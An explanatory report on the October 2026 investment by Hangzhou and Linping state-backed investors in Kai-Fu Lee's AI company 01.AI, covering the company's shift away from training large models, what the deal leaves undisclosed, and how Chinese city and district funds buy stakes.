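# The Hangzhou state investment in Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI (October 2026)

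## 01.AI before the investment

01.AI, in Chinese 零一万物 (Lingyi Wanwu), is an artificial intelligence company that the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in Beijing in 2023. It began by building large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and now sells AI software and services to companies and governments. At the end of October 2026 it secured several hundred million yuan (100 million yuan is about $14 million) from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026).

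A state-backed investor is a company or fund that a Chinese government body owns or controls. The investors in this deal are backed by the city government of Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China, and the district government of Linping, one of the city's manufacturing areas. Each Hangzhou district has its own government below the city's, with its own budget and investment companies.

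Hangzhou's state investment came while 01.AI was preparing to sell shares to the public. In July 2026, Lee told Bloomberg that the company was seeking a pre-IPO round, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A pre-IPO round is the last private sale of shares before a company's initial public offering (IPO), when it lists on a stock exchange. On the day of the Hangzhou announcement, 毛 (2026) reported in *杭州国资入股李开复创办的零一万物*, a short article for the financial paper STAR Market Daily, that 01.AI was at the pre-IPO stage.

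### Kai-Fu Lee and the Yi models

Lee was born in Taipei and moved to the United States as a boy. He earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 with a program that could recognize speech from people whose voices it had not been trained on. He worked at Apple and Silicon Graphics, set up Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and ran Google's China business from 2005 to 2009. He then founded the venture capital firm Innovation Works, later renamed Sinovation Ventures. His book *AI Superpowers* (2018) is about the rivalry between China and Silicon Valley.

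Lee's career helps 01.AI find customers. In a January 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that some AI companies can hire 300 salespeople, while 01.AI relied on his personal network to reach customers. KrASIA published a translation of the interview as *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*.

Sources date 01.AI's founding from March to June 2023 because they count from different events. Lee began assembling the team in March and opened for business in June, according to a Bloomberg interview published in the South China Morning Post as *China start-up 01.AI hits US$1 billion valuation*. Pandaily's *Kai-Fu Lee’s AI Startup, 01.AI, Completes Financing Round Raising Hundreds of Millions* reports that the company was established in May and that its core staff came from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Baidu.

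In November 2023 the company released its first models, Yi, with 6 billion and 34 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. The Yi models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download the trained parameters, run them on their own machines and adapt them. Many sources call this "open source". The larger model briefly led a ranking of open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

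The release and a valuation above $1 billion, less than eight months after Lee began hiring, made 01.AI one of the best-known AI start-ups in China. The press soon grouped it with Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan and StepFun as the "six AI tigers", the young Chinese companies that seemed most likely to rival OpenAI. Some English-language reports wrongly include DeepSeek in the group, but it was the company that did the most to disrupt the six.

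### The earlier funding rounds

Little is publicly known about who funded 01.AI's earlier work. The company-records service Tianyancha lists three completed funding rounds since the founding, according to *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (2026), a report on the Hangzhou deal by the technology site Zhidongxi (智东西). The report describes two of them and says both became known through the media, without a formal announcement from 01.AI.

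Lee himself told Bloomberg that 01.AI's valuation had passed $1 billion in its November 2023 funding round and that the cloud division of Alibaba, the Hangzhou e-commerce group, had taken part. Alibaba's division led the round, according to a 36Kr report cited by Liao (2023) in *Kaifu Lee’s 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says*. According to the same 36Kr report, 01.AI had been tens of millions of dollars in debt before the investment, partly because of model training.

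Unnamed insiders are the only source for the August 2024 funding round. They told 36Kr that 01.AI had raised "hundreds of millions of dollars". According to Pandaily's summary, they described the investors only as an international strategic investor, financial groups from Southeast Asia and several other institutions. Coverage in July 2026 still quoted the billion-dollar valuation from 2023, so the only starting point for estimating the company's value before the Hangzhou investment is a founder's statement from three years earlier.

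### Leaving the race for large models

Building a language model begins with pre-training, the most expensive stage, in which the model adjusts its parameters to predict an enormous body of text. Later, much cheaper stages adapt the model to particular uses. 01.AI changed course by retreating from pre-training in steps over roughly a year.

In an interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, available in English as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), Lee described 01.AI's first steps away from the largest models. In May 2024 the company released Yi-Large, which he said was neither fast nor cheap. It was planning a still larger model, Yi-X-Large, but Lee dropped it between May and June and put the effort into Yi-Lightning, a faster and cheaper model released in October. By the third quarter he had decided that 01.AI should leave the largest models to others, and talks with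 Alibaba followed.

Accounts differ on what happened to the staff. According to 36Kr's account in TechNode (2025), 01.AI laid off its entire pre-training and infrastructure teams in mid-December 2024, including people in Silicon Valley. Infrastructure engineers keep the clusters of AI chips running. By the end of the month, 36Kr reported, the pre-training team had job offers from Tongyi, the Alibaba unit behind the Qwen models, and the infrastructure team had offers from Alibaba Cloud. Lee described the same events as a partnership. On 2 January 2025 the two companies announced a joint laboratory for industrial models. Most of 01.AI's training and infrastructure staff joined it as Alibaba employees, while a small team stayed at 01.AI.

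On 6 January, Lee used WeChat to deny a rumour that he had sold the teams (Wu and Lu, 2025, *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*). When LatePost asked whether Alibaba had paid anything beyond taking on the staff, he said only that the arrangement was not an acquisition of the company's assets. When 36Kr asked whether the employees had had a choice, he declined to go into details. His denial of a sale therefore leaves open whether 01.AI received something in return.

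Lee's main reason was money. He told LatePost that a start-up would spend $200 million to $300 million a year if it kept training huge models on 5,000 to 10,000 chips. He put 01.AI's 2024 revenue at a little over 100 million yuan, so that spending would have been about 14 to 21 times as much. Chinese start-ups also had fewer chips than American ones and raised far less money.

Lee's second reason was technical. AI companies had relied on the "scaling law", the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. Lee thought the returns were now shrinking. A developer that went from 100,000 chips to a million might get only the improvement expected from 300,000. He still saw a use for giant models as "teachers", which label data and generate practice text for smaller ones. But a start-up could use a large company's model for this, and Alibaba was already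 a shareholder in 01.AI.

At this point Lee had not given up pre-training altogether. He said 01.AI would keep training models up to the size of Yi-Lightning as long as they outperformed free open models. If open models overtook them, the company would make "pragmatic choices".

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Anyone could now build on a very capable model without paying to train one. By March, 01.AI had stopped training its own large models and relied entirely on DeepSeek's, according to The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*.

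In July 2026 Lee gave a simpler explanation, attributing the change of course to the "DeepSeek moment", according to Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO*, which cited his Bloomberg interview. The dates don't quite fit, because he had cancelled Yi-X-Large more than half a year before DeepSeek released R1, and most of the training staff had gone to Alibaba 18 days before the release. DeepSeek can explain why 01.AI gave up its mid-sized models as well, but not why it stopped competing to build the largest ones.

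### Foresight or defeat

Many people in China read these events as a defeat. *李开复内部讲话* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), printed in full Lee's speech for the company's third anniversary. In it, Lee recalled outsiders predicting that the team would fall apart. A friend advised him to cut the staff to ten and live off the money in the bank for a decade or more. At the worst point a third of the desks stood empty, and almost nobody clapped when Lee presented the new strategy to employees.

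Wu Shichun, the founding partner of Plum Ventures, called many AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion) "unipigs" because they raised a lot of money and earned little. zhangxinyue (2025) quotes the remark in *Only DeepSeek, Alibaba, and ByteDance Will Survive AI Competition in China* and counts 01.AI among the companies that DeepSeek had forced to scale back.

A later essay from 虎嗅网, *曾经最像“中国OpenAI”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* ("The company once most like 'China's OpenAI' has begun to earn the government's money", 2026), criticised Lee's explanation. Lee calls the new business "AI 2.0", meaning AI connected to a company's real operations. The essay treats the term as a sales pitch that has no agreed definition and makes a forced choice look like a plan. It adds that 01.AI has less protection from competitors now that it depends on models anyone can download, and that at least six senior executives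 had left in three years. LatePost had already named three who left in 2024, including the former head of pre-training. Lee answered that some people leave to pursue more ambitious research, and that large companies were poaching staff with enormous salaries.

There is decent evidence that Lee saw the problem early. In March 2024, ten months before R1, he told a conference in Hong Kong that a "reckoning" was coming for AI companies that failed to turn a profit, as Hetzner (2024) reported for Fortune. But 01.AI released Yi-Large two months later, and Lee himself described it as a step towards the very large models he later gave up. Even an early decision to give them up would not show that the company was keeping up, because a firm that cannot pay for its next model is falling behind.

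Lee's argument is weakest where he extends it from 01.AI to start-ups in general. In January 2025 he said that only the technology giants could afford this path. Two months later he predicted that three Chinese model developers would survive: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance (Bloomberg, *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout*, 2025). That has not happened so far. Zhipu and MiniMax kept training models and listed in Hong Kong early in 2026, each at a value above 100 billion yuan, according to 虎嗅网's account of the speech. Moonshot and StepFun also carried on. Of the other five tigers, only Baichuan turned to a specialised market, medicine.

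The retreat was probably still right for 01.AI. At the rate of spending Lee described, even a round of several hundred million dollars would have lasted a few years at most, with no guarantee of a better model. Other start-ups, however, found investors willing to keep funding them. 01.AI did not take that route, either by choice or because it lacked backers.

### What remains of the model company

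01.AI now adapts other developers' open-weight models to its customers' needs. According to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, it uses DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM, and fine-tunes them by giving them a short further round of training on narrower material. It combines the models with a software platform that organises a client's scattered data, called Wance AI (万策AI) in Chinese, as 智东西 reported. The models and software usually run on the client's own servers, since many businesses do not want sensitive records to leave their own systems. The company had about 240 employees in July 2026. Lee said that month that only firms with "essentially bottomless balance sheets" could still justify building models from scratch.

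In August the company also stopped selling model access to the general public. Its open platform had let outside developers try its models and pay to use them in their own programs. 01.AI stopped new registrations and payments on 10 August 2026 and closed the service at midnight on 3 September, according to 凤凰网科技's *零一万物：大模型开放平台将逐步停止面向用户提供在线体验等相关服务* (2026). Customers had until 3 December to claim back unspent balances. The company said it was closing the platform to focus more on AI for businesses. Three days before the announcement, Lee had said at a book event that he wanted the market to see 01.AI as a service provider that helps companies adopt AI, not simply as a model company, according to *「零一萬物」李開復回應公司上市進度* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (UDN).

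*李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？* (张, 2026), a friendly profile on Hangzhou's news portal, presents 01.AI's move as giving the city its next flagship headquarters for general-purpose large models, after DeepSeek and Qwen. The same article also reports that Lee pulled out of the costly model race and that 01.AI's platform lets customers choose between DeepSeek and Qwen, a policy he calls "model freedom". The second description is the accurate one, because Hangzhou already had two of the country's leading model developers and 01.AI builds on their work.

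## What 01.AI, Hangzhou and Linping agreed

01.AI signed the agreement with Hangzhou and Linping on 28 October 2026 and announced it two days later. State-backed investors from the city and the district will together invest several hundred million yuan in the company. 01.AI will place its headquarters in Linping and build a base there for "industrial AI transformation", its term for using AI in the core operations of established businesses.

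The Chinese press reported the news on Friday morning in nearly the same words. 毛's item went online at 10:24. National Business Daily's *零一万物获杭州国资数亿元投资 总部将落地杭州* (2026) and the longer report from 智东西 followed at 10:40. All three describe state-owned capital from the city and district as investing "in linkage" (联动), a phrase that three newsrooms are unlikely to have chosen independently. The reports are best read as repeating a single source, the company.

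Three articles in Hangzhou's own media instead present the agreement as a "headquarters project". The news portal 杭州网 published *零一万物落地临平，一场“万物生长”的开始* (2026) on 31 October, Hangzhou Daily published *“牵手”零一万物总部项目 临平走出AI产业融合新路径* (2026) on 6 November, and 张's profile of Lee came out on 8 November. None of them mentions that the city and district are buying into 01.AI, which is odd because two of them list Linping's subsidies for AI companies in detail.

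What the public knows about the investment therefore comes from 01.AI's announcement. There is little reason to doubt the investment is real, because a company preparing to list would take a great risk by inventing a state shareholder. It is less clear what the parties signed on 28 October. A promise to move a headquarters and a contract to buy shares can be separate documents, and nobody has said whether the parties signed both that day.

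Lee gave 张 the only account of the negotiations. 01.AI and Hangzhou talked for about a month. Lee said Hangzhou was the only city to produce a complete plan in that time, and that every detail of the headquarters was settled too. This suggests he was also talking to other cities. He also said that a company hoping to list next year needs a city that understands and supports it. A month is quick for a headquarters move and would be very quick for investors to examine a company's accounts and agree a price for its shares, but Lee did not say whether the month included that work.

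### The headquarters and the base

The announcement does not give a date for the move or an address in Linping, or say whether 01.AI will keep a large office in Beijing. National Business Daily wrote that the headquarters would move after the funding round. A week later, Hangzhou Daily wrote that the project had already "formally landed" in Linping.

The base is the part of the agreement closest to 01.AI's business. According to 智东西, Hangzhou will find local companies willing to try AI on real work, and 01.AI will provide the technology, products and installation staff. The announcement lists three fields for projects: business management, production, and supply-chain coordination, such as ordering parts and scheduling deliveries. 01.AI has set up similar bases in Neijiang and Wuhan.

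The plan is to start with a few leading companies and turn what works there into standard products. 01.AI would then sell these elsewhere in China and abroad as a "Hangzhou model", according to 金融界's *杭州国资数亿元入局，李开复的零一万物加速冲刺IPO* (2026), a commentary favourable to the company. Neither the company nor the local media have said how many projects there will be, who will pay for them or which manufacturers have signed up.

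张 reports that Linping and 01.AI also agreed to build an export programme called "Linping Smart Chain Global" (临平智链全球), which the national coverage left out. The programme will use AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps, to help local companies sell goods and services overseas. Hangzhou Daily lists further areas, including data analysis, computing supply and training, but says Linping wants to explore their potential, so they are probably hopes rather than terms of the agreement.

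01.AI had already worked with one company in Linping, Jiyi AI (极逸人工智能), which is based in the district's "Computing Power Town". They worked on an agent that sets the numerical balance of video games, which is now in public testing. This is some evidence that the two sides knew each other before October, but it shows little about factories, which both sides give as the reason for choosing Linping.

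### Where the accounts disagree

Accounts differ most on what kind of company is coming. The "large model headquarters" label in 张's profile had appeared in almost the same words in 杭州网 eight days earlier, so the two articles are not independent confirmation of it. 杭州网 also said 01.AI focused on developing and training large models, which the company had stopped doing by March 2025.

According to Hangzhou Daily, Linping wants to attract suppliers and start-ups with 01.AI as the "core large model". If 01.AI keeps to its present approach, that model will be another developer's, and any company can use it without moving to Linping. 01.AI can instead offer its neighbours its software and its experience of installing AI in businesses.

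杭州网 wrote on 31 October that the two sides "may" set up a joint investment fund, and Hangzhou Daily wrote on 6 November that they "will". Neither gave the fund's size, and no announcement between the two reports explains the change.

金融界 quoted Lee as saying that Hangzhou, with its lively private sector, could become "one of the main battlegrounds" for industrial AI, while 杭州网 quoted him as saying it could become "the main battleground". The difference is small, but as with the other differences, the local version is grander.

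### How much "several hundred million yuan" is

The announcement gives the amount as 数亿元 (*shu yi yuan*), where 数 means "several" and 亿 means 100 million. The lowest sum that fits is about 200 million yuan, though many readers would assume at least 300 million. The highest is just under 1 billion, since a company that had raised more would normally say so. The amount is a total, so it includes both the city's and the district's money.

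A range of 200 million to 900 million yuan was worth about $30 million to $135 million at the end of October, when a dollar bought about 6.68 yuan. The exchange rate comes from IT之家's *曝“飞行相机鼻祖”零零无限估值达 10 亿美元，跻身独角兽行列* (2026), a news item about a drone maker.

Even the top of that range is less than the $200 million to $300 million that Lee said a start-up would need each year to keep training the largest models. It is also less than 01.AI raised in August 2024, if insiders were right that the company raised "hundreds of millions of dollars". 金融界 conceded that the sum was "not very large". It is still a lot of money for a company of about 240 people, at roughly $125,000 to $560,000 per employee.

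Other Chinese AI companies raised far more in 2026, partly from state-backed investors. DeepSeek raised 100 billion to 105.5 billion yuan in a round completed in November, according to IT之家, which cited a Securities Times report based on people familiar with the deal. That is at least 110 times what 01.AI can have received from Hangzhou. State investors supplied more than a fifth of DeepSeek's money, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Their share alone was more than 20 times the top of the range for 01.AI.

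In May, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot, took investment from state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai and from the state-owned telephone company China Mobile. By then it had raised more than $3.9 billion since the start of the year, according to *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026). That total includes money from non-state investors.

Hangzhou government-backed firms had also invested earlier in Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, joining a March 2025 funding round that raised over 1 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI startup Zhipu secures over $140 million in new strategic funding* (2025).

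| Company | Period | Money raised | State-backed investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | March 2025 | Over 1 billion yuan | Hangzhou City Investment Industry Fund and others |
| Moonshot | January to May 2026 | Over $3.9 billion (about 26 billion yuan) | Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, a fund under Shanghai Guosheng Group, China Mobile |
| 01.AI | October 2026 | Several hundred million yuan | Not named |
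| DeepSeek | November 2026 | 100 billion to 105.5 billion yuan | China Mobile, China Telecom and others |

The gap in size is partly due to the companies' different businesses. Unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot, 01.AI does not have to pay for training frontier models, so it needs engineers and salespeople more than it needs tens of thousands of chips.

The mix of investors may matter more than the size of the round. Meituan, the food delivery group, led Moonshot's round through its venture arm. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest contributors to the partnership through which outside investors entered DeepSeek. These private companies were risking their own money, so their willingness to pay is some check on the price. 01.AI announced only state-backed investors and has not mentioned any private investor taking part on the same terms.

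### What the parties have not disclosed

Private companies often keep the terms of a funding round to themselves, and by 01.AI's standards this one was open, since the company announced it at all. Even so, 01.AI and the two governments have left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the deal:

- Which companies or funds are investing, and how the sum divides between city and district. For Zhipu's round in 2025, by contrast, TechNode could name the Hangzhou City Investment Industry Fund and give its registered capital, 10 billion yuan.
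- The valuation and the stake.
- The type of share. Investors at this stage often ask for preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack, such as being paid first if the company fails. Voting rights also vary: most of DeepSeek's outside investors have none, according to 世界新聞網.
- When the money arrives, and whether it comes at once or in instalments.
- What 01.AI must do in return. The investors could have set conditions on hiring, spending or tax in Linping, or on the date of a stock market listing.
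- How many of the company's employees will move to Linping.
- How 01.AI will spend the money, beyond its general aim of bringing AI into businesses.

The missing valuation matters most, because without it nobody can tell whether Hangzhou paid a fair price. An investor's stake is the investment divided by the post-money valuation, which is the company's value including the new money. If 01.AI was still worth $1 billion, its 2023 valuation, 200 million yuan would buy about 3% of the company and 900 million yuan about 13%. Doubling the valuation would halve these stakes. The public figures are therefore consistent with both a token holding and a stake large enough to give the two governments real influence.

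In *時代變革 李開復：AI產業絕對不是泡沫* (2026), an interview published by the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 on 11 November, Lee said that current valuations of AI companies are to some extent plucked out of the air. He was speaking about the industry in general and did not mention the price Hangzhou had paid.

It is also uncertain whether Hangzhou's money belongs to the pre-IPO round that Lee was seeking in July. Several outlets described 01.AI as being at the pre-IPO stage, which does not establish that the money was part of that round. According to The Standard, Lee had told Bloomberg that he expected to finish the round at about the time 01.AI published its first annual results. Its financial year ends in December, so those results could hardly appear before 2027. The investment may be the first part of a larger round, with other investors to follow, or Lee may have closed the round early.

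According to the same July report, 01.AI was then dismantling its offshore holding structure, in which a parent company registered outside China sits above the Chinese business. The announcement does not say which company in the group is issuing the new shares, or whether the restructuring has to finish before they are issued.

### Since the announcement

More publicity followed in the five weeks after the announcement, but the missing terms were still not disclosed. The only company-registry report about 01.AI from this period concerns Huizhou, in Guangdong province. On 3 November the financial news service 人民财讯 reported in *零一万物成立信息技术公司 含多项AI相关业务* (2026) that 01.AI had set up a subsidiary there with a registered capital of 10 million yuan, wholly owned by 01.AI's Beijing company. The group was therefore still expanding through its Beijing company a few days after the signing, although a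 business can move its headquarters without moving its older subsidiaries.

DeepSeek's funding round shows how much a registry filing can reveal. When the company updated its entry in November, IT之家 could report the increase in its registered capital, the partnership that had become a shareholder, the partnership's 31 new members and the percentage that the largest had contributed. The filing did not establish DeepSeek's valuation. One report put it at 615.5 billion yuan post-money, while 世界新聞網's *中國AI行業最大單輪融資 促DeepSeek梁文鋒身價飆550億美元* put it at 607.8 billion and noted that DeepSeek had not confirmed the figure.

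No comparable report has named a Hangzhou shareholder in 01.AI, perhaps only because the investors have not yet paid or the company has not yet updated its entry. If 01.AI lists in Hong Kong, the exchange will require its prospectus to identify pre-IPO investors and state what they paid. For now, the best guide to who is investing, and on what terms, is how Hangzhou and its districts usually buy into companies.

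## How city and district funds buy a stake

Chinese local governments usually invest in companies indirectly, through either a government investment fund, which gets at least part of its money from a public budget, or a state-owned company that invests its own capital. 01.AI has not said which kind of investor is joining it. The difference matters because the central government has strict rules for government investment funds, which may not apply to a state-owned company using its own money.

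By 2024 China had 2,023 government funds for industry and venture capital, and investors had committed 6.44 trillion yuan to them. These figures come from *新规破解科创投资痛点*, a commentary on the newest central government rules, written by 张驰 (2026) of the rating agency Lianhe.

### Where the money comes from

The Finance Ministry's basic rules for these funds, *政府投资基金暂行管理办法* (2015), let a local government draw on three budgets. Money in the general public budget comes mostly from taxes, in the "government fund" budget mostly from sales of land-use rights, and in the state capital budget from profits that state-owned companies hand over. That local government has to approve each new fund.

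A government can also send budget money through a state-owned company. The General Office of the State Council (2025), which issues policy for China's cabinet, said in a January 2025 guideline that the rules on government investment still apply in principle if a government puts capital into such a company specifically to pay for a fund.

State-owned companies may also invest their own money. In 2025 Shangcheng, another Hangzhou district, published draft rules (*上城区高质量发展基金管理暂行办法*) for a development fund of at least 10 billion yuan. The fund combines the district's older funds, budget money and capital from district-owned companies, so a single investment can contain more than one kind of public money.

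The General Office forbids local governments to pay into funds through illegal borrowing or to create new "hidden debt", which a government must repay but does not show on its books. It also bars them from forcing state-owned companies or banks to contribute. Fujian province's implementing rules (*福建省政府投资基金管理实施细则*) also bar its funds from taking the proceeds of local government bonds.

State-owned companies can still borrow for themselves, though less freely than before. Many cities have financing companies that used to borrow for roads and housing. In *加速政府投资基金的规范化及市场化运营*, which examines the guideline from these companies' perspective, the analyst 周晓庆 (2025) writes that the authorities now tightly control their new borrowing and that many are becoming industrial investors. A fund brings such a company money from the government budget and may later provide income.

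The rating agency 中诚信国际 reviewed the credit rating of Hangzhou Capital, Hangzhou's main state investment company, in *杭州市国有资本投资运营有限公司2025年度跟踪评级报告* (2025). Companies mainly need a rating to borrow, so even the money Hangzhou Capital invests as its "own" could come partly from borrowing.

### Hangzhou's funds

Hangzhou has several funds, under different state-owned companies, for companies of different sizes. Hangzhou Capital manages the Runmiao fund, which the city launched in November 2025 for technology start-ups less than five years old. GMT8 Press' *Hangzhou Runmiao Fund officially launched* (2025) gives the fund's size as 2 billion yuan (20 billion in the headline) and its term as 20 years. The fund may invest no more than 5 million yuan in one company and may not become the largest shareholder. 01.AI is young enough to qualify, but an investment of "several hundred million yuan" would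 be at least 40 times the limit.

Of the publicly named city funds, the Hangzhou City Investment Industry Fund looks like the most plausible investor in 01.AI. This is a guess, based on the fund having enough money (10 billion yuan) and having backed Zhipu. It belongs to Hangzhou City Investment, another of the city's companies, and TechNode (2025) describes its purpose as promoting industry and urban development.

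The city also wanted an AI industry fund of 100 billion yuan by the end of 2025, according to China Daily's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025). It is unclear from the article whether this would be one fund or the combined size of many.

Districts have funds too. Linping's best-known one, for the computing industry, totals 400 million yuan, Hangzhou Daily reported. If Linping paid 200 million yuan for its stake in 01.AI, that would use up half the fund, so the district's share may be small, or its money may come from elsewhere, such as a district-owned company.

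Shangcheng's draft would allocate at least 3 billion yuan to venture capital, mainly for start-ups, and at least 7 billion to an industry fund, mainly for growing and mature companies. 01.AI is preparing to list, so it would fit the industry fund better. Each fund could invest up to 40% of its money directly in companies. The rest would go through sub-funds run by professional managers. The district would be a limited partner in these sub-funds, meaning it would put in money but not manage them.

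### From proposal to payment

Linping's procedure is not public, so Shangcheng's draft is the closest available guide. It covers most of the steps a district investor must take, though Linping's limits and deadlines may differ.

A government department, a subdistrict, an industrial park or a district-owned company first recommends the business. The district's investment company, Shangcheng Capital, then has five working days to decide whether to open a file. If it does, it sets out the size of the investment, the policy goals, the division of returns and the exit plan.

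The fund's management company then carries out due diligence, with outside accountants and lawyers if necessary, and normally has to finish within 30 working days. With a company like 01.AI, investors would want to know how much of the signed business has turned into revenue, who owns the software, and which company in the group they are buying into.

Shangcheng's draft gives no method for setting the price and leaves it to negotiation. City News Service's *Shanghai Issues Guidelines to Support State-Owned Capital’s Role of Lead Investor* cites industry insiders who say that state-backed investors mostly join as co-investors and treat the price a market investor has accepted as a sign of quality. The lead investor carries the main risk of getting the valuation wrong. Shanghai now wants its own state funds to lead more often and get better at pricing. 01.AI has announced no private investor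 in this round, so Hangzhou and Linping either settled the price themselves or relied on an undisclosed investor.

After due diligence, Shangcheng Capital consults the district's investment promotion bureau and its science and technology bureau, then reports to the district's top Party and government leaders before anyone votes. If the industry fund wants to put more than 100 million yuan directly into a company, the decision goes to a committee chaired by the head of the district government. At least three outside specialists must attend, and two-thirds of those present must agree. If the district government considers the investment important enough, its executive meeting must also approve it.

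The whole process should normally take no more than 90 days. Shangcheng's timetable allows up to 30 working days for due diligence, but it can take less time, so the month of talks that Lee described could fit. Officials may also have begun their checks before the talks, or left part of the share purchase for later.

This procedure is in some tension with the central guideline, although Shangcheng cites the guideline as a basis for its rules. The General Office told government departments not to use administrative means to interfere in a fund's individual investments, but in Shangcheng the district head runs the committee that votes on large investments. Fujian's departments, by contrast, generally take no part in investment decisions and do not pick projects.

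Once the investment is approved, the management company negotiates the final terms and signs the contract, and a commercial bank that holds the fund's money pays it out. The contract must state when and how the fund can exit, for instance by selling its shares or having a shareholder buy them back. An investor can pay everything at once or in instalments tied to events such as the opening of an office, so some or all of a published sum may not have been paid yet.

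Board rights depend on the contract. An investor with a few per cent of a private company may get a board seat, the right to send a non-voting observer, or a veto over a few decisions such as selling the business. Shangcheng's draft does not mention board seats, but it limits a direct stake to 10% and bars the fund from being the largest shareholder, unless the district government decides otherwise. These limits are meant to keep the fund a minority investor, though it can still have influence if the company also depends on the same government for customers and office space. 01.AI has not disclosed any board or veto rights for Hangzhou or Linping.

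### How a city and a district share an investment

No published formula sets how much a Hangzhou district pays when it invests alongside the city. The General Office discourages a government from setting up several funds for the same industry, but it allows different funds to support the same project on market terms. Joint investment by a city and a district is therefore normal and needs no special permission.

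The closest recent example in Hangzhou is a 1 billion yuan venture fund that the AI company Zhipu and the investment firm Jiangmen Ventures registered in Shangcheng in September 2026. Two local state-backed limited partners together hold 60%, according to a company announcement by QuantGroup (2026), another partner in the fund. Judging by their names, one belongs to the district and the other to the city's Hangzhou City Investment group. The announcement does not give their separate shares. The partners have until September 2031 to pay in their commitments, so the fund may currently hold much less than 1 billion yuan.

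Guangzhou may contribute at most 35% of its 20 billion yuan AI fund, and the city and its districts together at most 40%, according to Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader*. If the city contributes its full 35%, the districts can add only 5%, even though a district may gain most from a company that moves there.

A city and a district can buy shares separately, in which case both should appear as shareholders. They can also invest through a partnership created for that one investment, which then becomes the only new shareholder. Shangcheng's draft allows both methods. If 01.AI's company registry entry shows a single unfamiliar partnership, readers will have to look up its partners to find the city and the district.

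### What governments ask for in return

The most common condition is that the company moves its registered office, its headquarters, or both. The registered office is a legal address that largely determines which local tax office the company deals with, while the headquarters is where its managers work. A company can move its registration in weeks without moving most of its staff, so a carefully written contract will cover both.

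For 01.AI, the headquarters and the base are on record. 张 wrote on 8 November that Lee had already moved the headquarters' *hukou*, a person's household registration, to Hangzhou. This could mean that 01.AI has changed its legal address, or it could be a figure of speech. The article does not mention a registry entry.

Governments also commonly set targets for tax payments, jobs, output or research spending, often over several years. A company that falls short may lose later instalments or subsidies. There is no public evidence that 01.AI's agreement includes such targets. It would be unsurprising if it did, but the targets usually set for factories would suit 01.AI badly, since a small software company cannot promise large output or thousands of jobs.

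A reinvestment requirement, in Chinese *fantou* (返投), obliges a company or fund that takes local government money to bring a set amount of investment to the area. It is most common in funds. A city that joins a fund as a limited partner may require the manager to invest one or two times the city's contribution in local businesses. When a government buys shares in a company directly, the company can make a similar promise. It might do this by building offices, setting up subsidiaries or persuading suppliers to come, depending on what counts under the contract.

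The closest thing on record to a reinvestment requirement for 01.AI is its planned joint fund with Linping. Hangzhou Daily calls it a corporate venture capital fund, through which an operating company invests in other businesses, and says it will back companies in Linping's supply chains. 杭州网 describes the targets as companies and projects set up in the district. The fund would have much the same effect as a requirement, but neither article mentions an amount that 01.AI has to invest, so it may be a shared plan rather than an obligation.

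Zhipu's case is similar. A Hangzhou City Investment fund bought a stake in the company in March 2025, and 18 months later a Zhipu affiliate joined the new venture fund in Shangcheng. No source shows that Hangzhou made the venture fund a condition of its investment in Zhipu, but the sequence suggests that the city likes to follow a stake in an AI company with a fund that may attract other companies around it.

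### A hypothetical example

The figures in this example are invented, and none of them comes from 01.AI's agreement. Suppose that state-backed investors put 500 million yuan into a company at a post-money valuation of 10 billion yuan:

- The investors' stake is 500 million divided by 10 billion, or 5%.
- The company's value before the investment was 9.5 billion yuan, and its earlier shareholders now own 95% of it.
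- If the city pays 300 million yuan and the district 200 million, the city holds 3% and the district 2%.
- With a reinvestment requirement of 1.5 times the whole investment, the company must bring 750 million yuan of investment to the district.
- If the requirement applies only to the district's 200 million yuan, the amount falls to 300 million.

The valuation affects the size of the stake but not the reinvestment requirement. At 5 billion yuan, the same money would buy 10%, and the company would still have to invest 750 million yuan in the district. A district that cares mainly about local growth may therefore pay a high price for shares, which suits a founder who does not want to give up much of the company. Taxpayers then bear more of the risk that the shares turn out to be worth less than the district paid.

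Even if the company spent all the money it received in the district, it would also have to find at least 250 million yuan elsewhere to reach 750 million. It could do this through a joint fund, but if state-backed partners supplied 60% of a 750 million yuan fund, as they do in Zhipu's, 450 million of the "new" investment would be public money too. The headline multiple therefore means little without knowing whose money counts under the contract.

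### The central rules

Central officials have tried to curb this kind of bargaining for years because much of it moves businesses around without creating new ones. When a company moves its headquarters from Beijing to Hangzhou, Linping gains at Beijing's expense, and China as a whole gains only if the company does better there. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the January 2025 guideline, lists poaching companies and talent from neighbours among the problems the guideline was meant to reduce.

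Item 17 of the General Office's guideline forbids establishing government investment funds "for the purpose of attracting investment". It only encourages local governments to reduce or abolish reinvestment ratios, so reinvestment requirements remain legal under the guideline.

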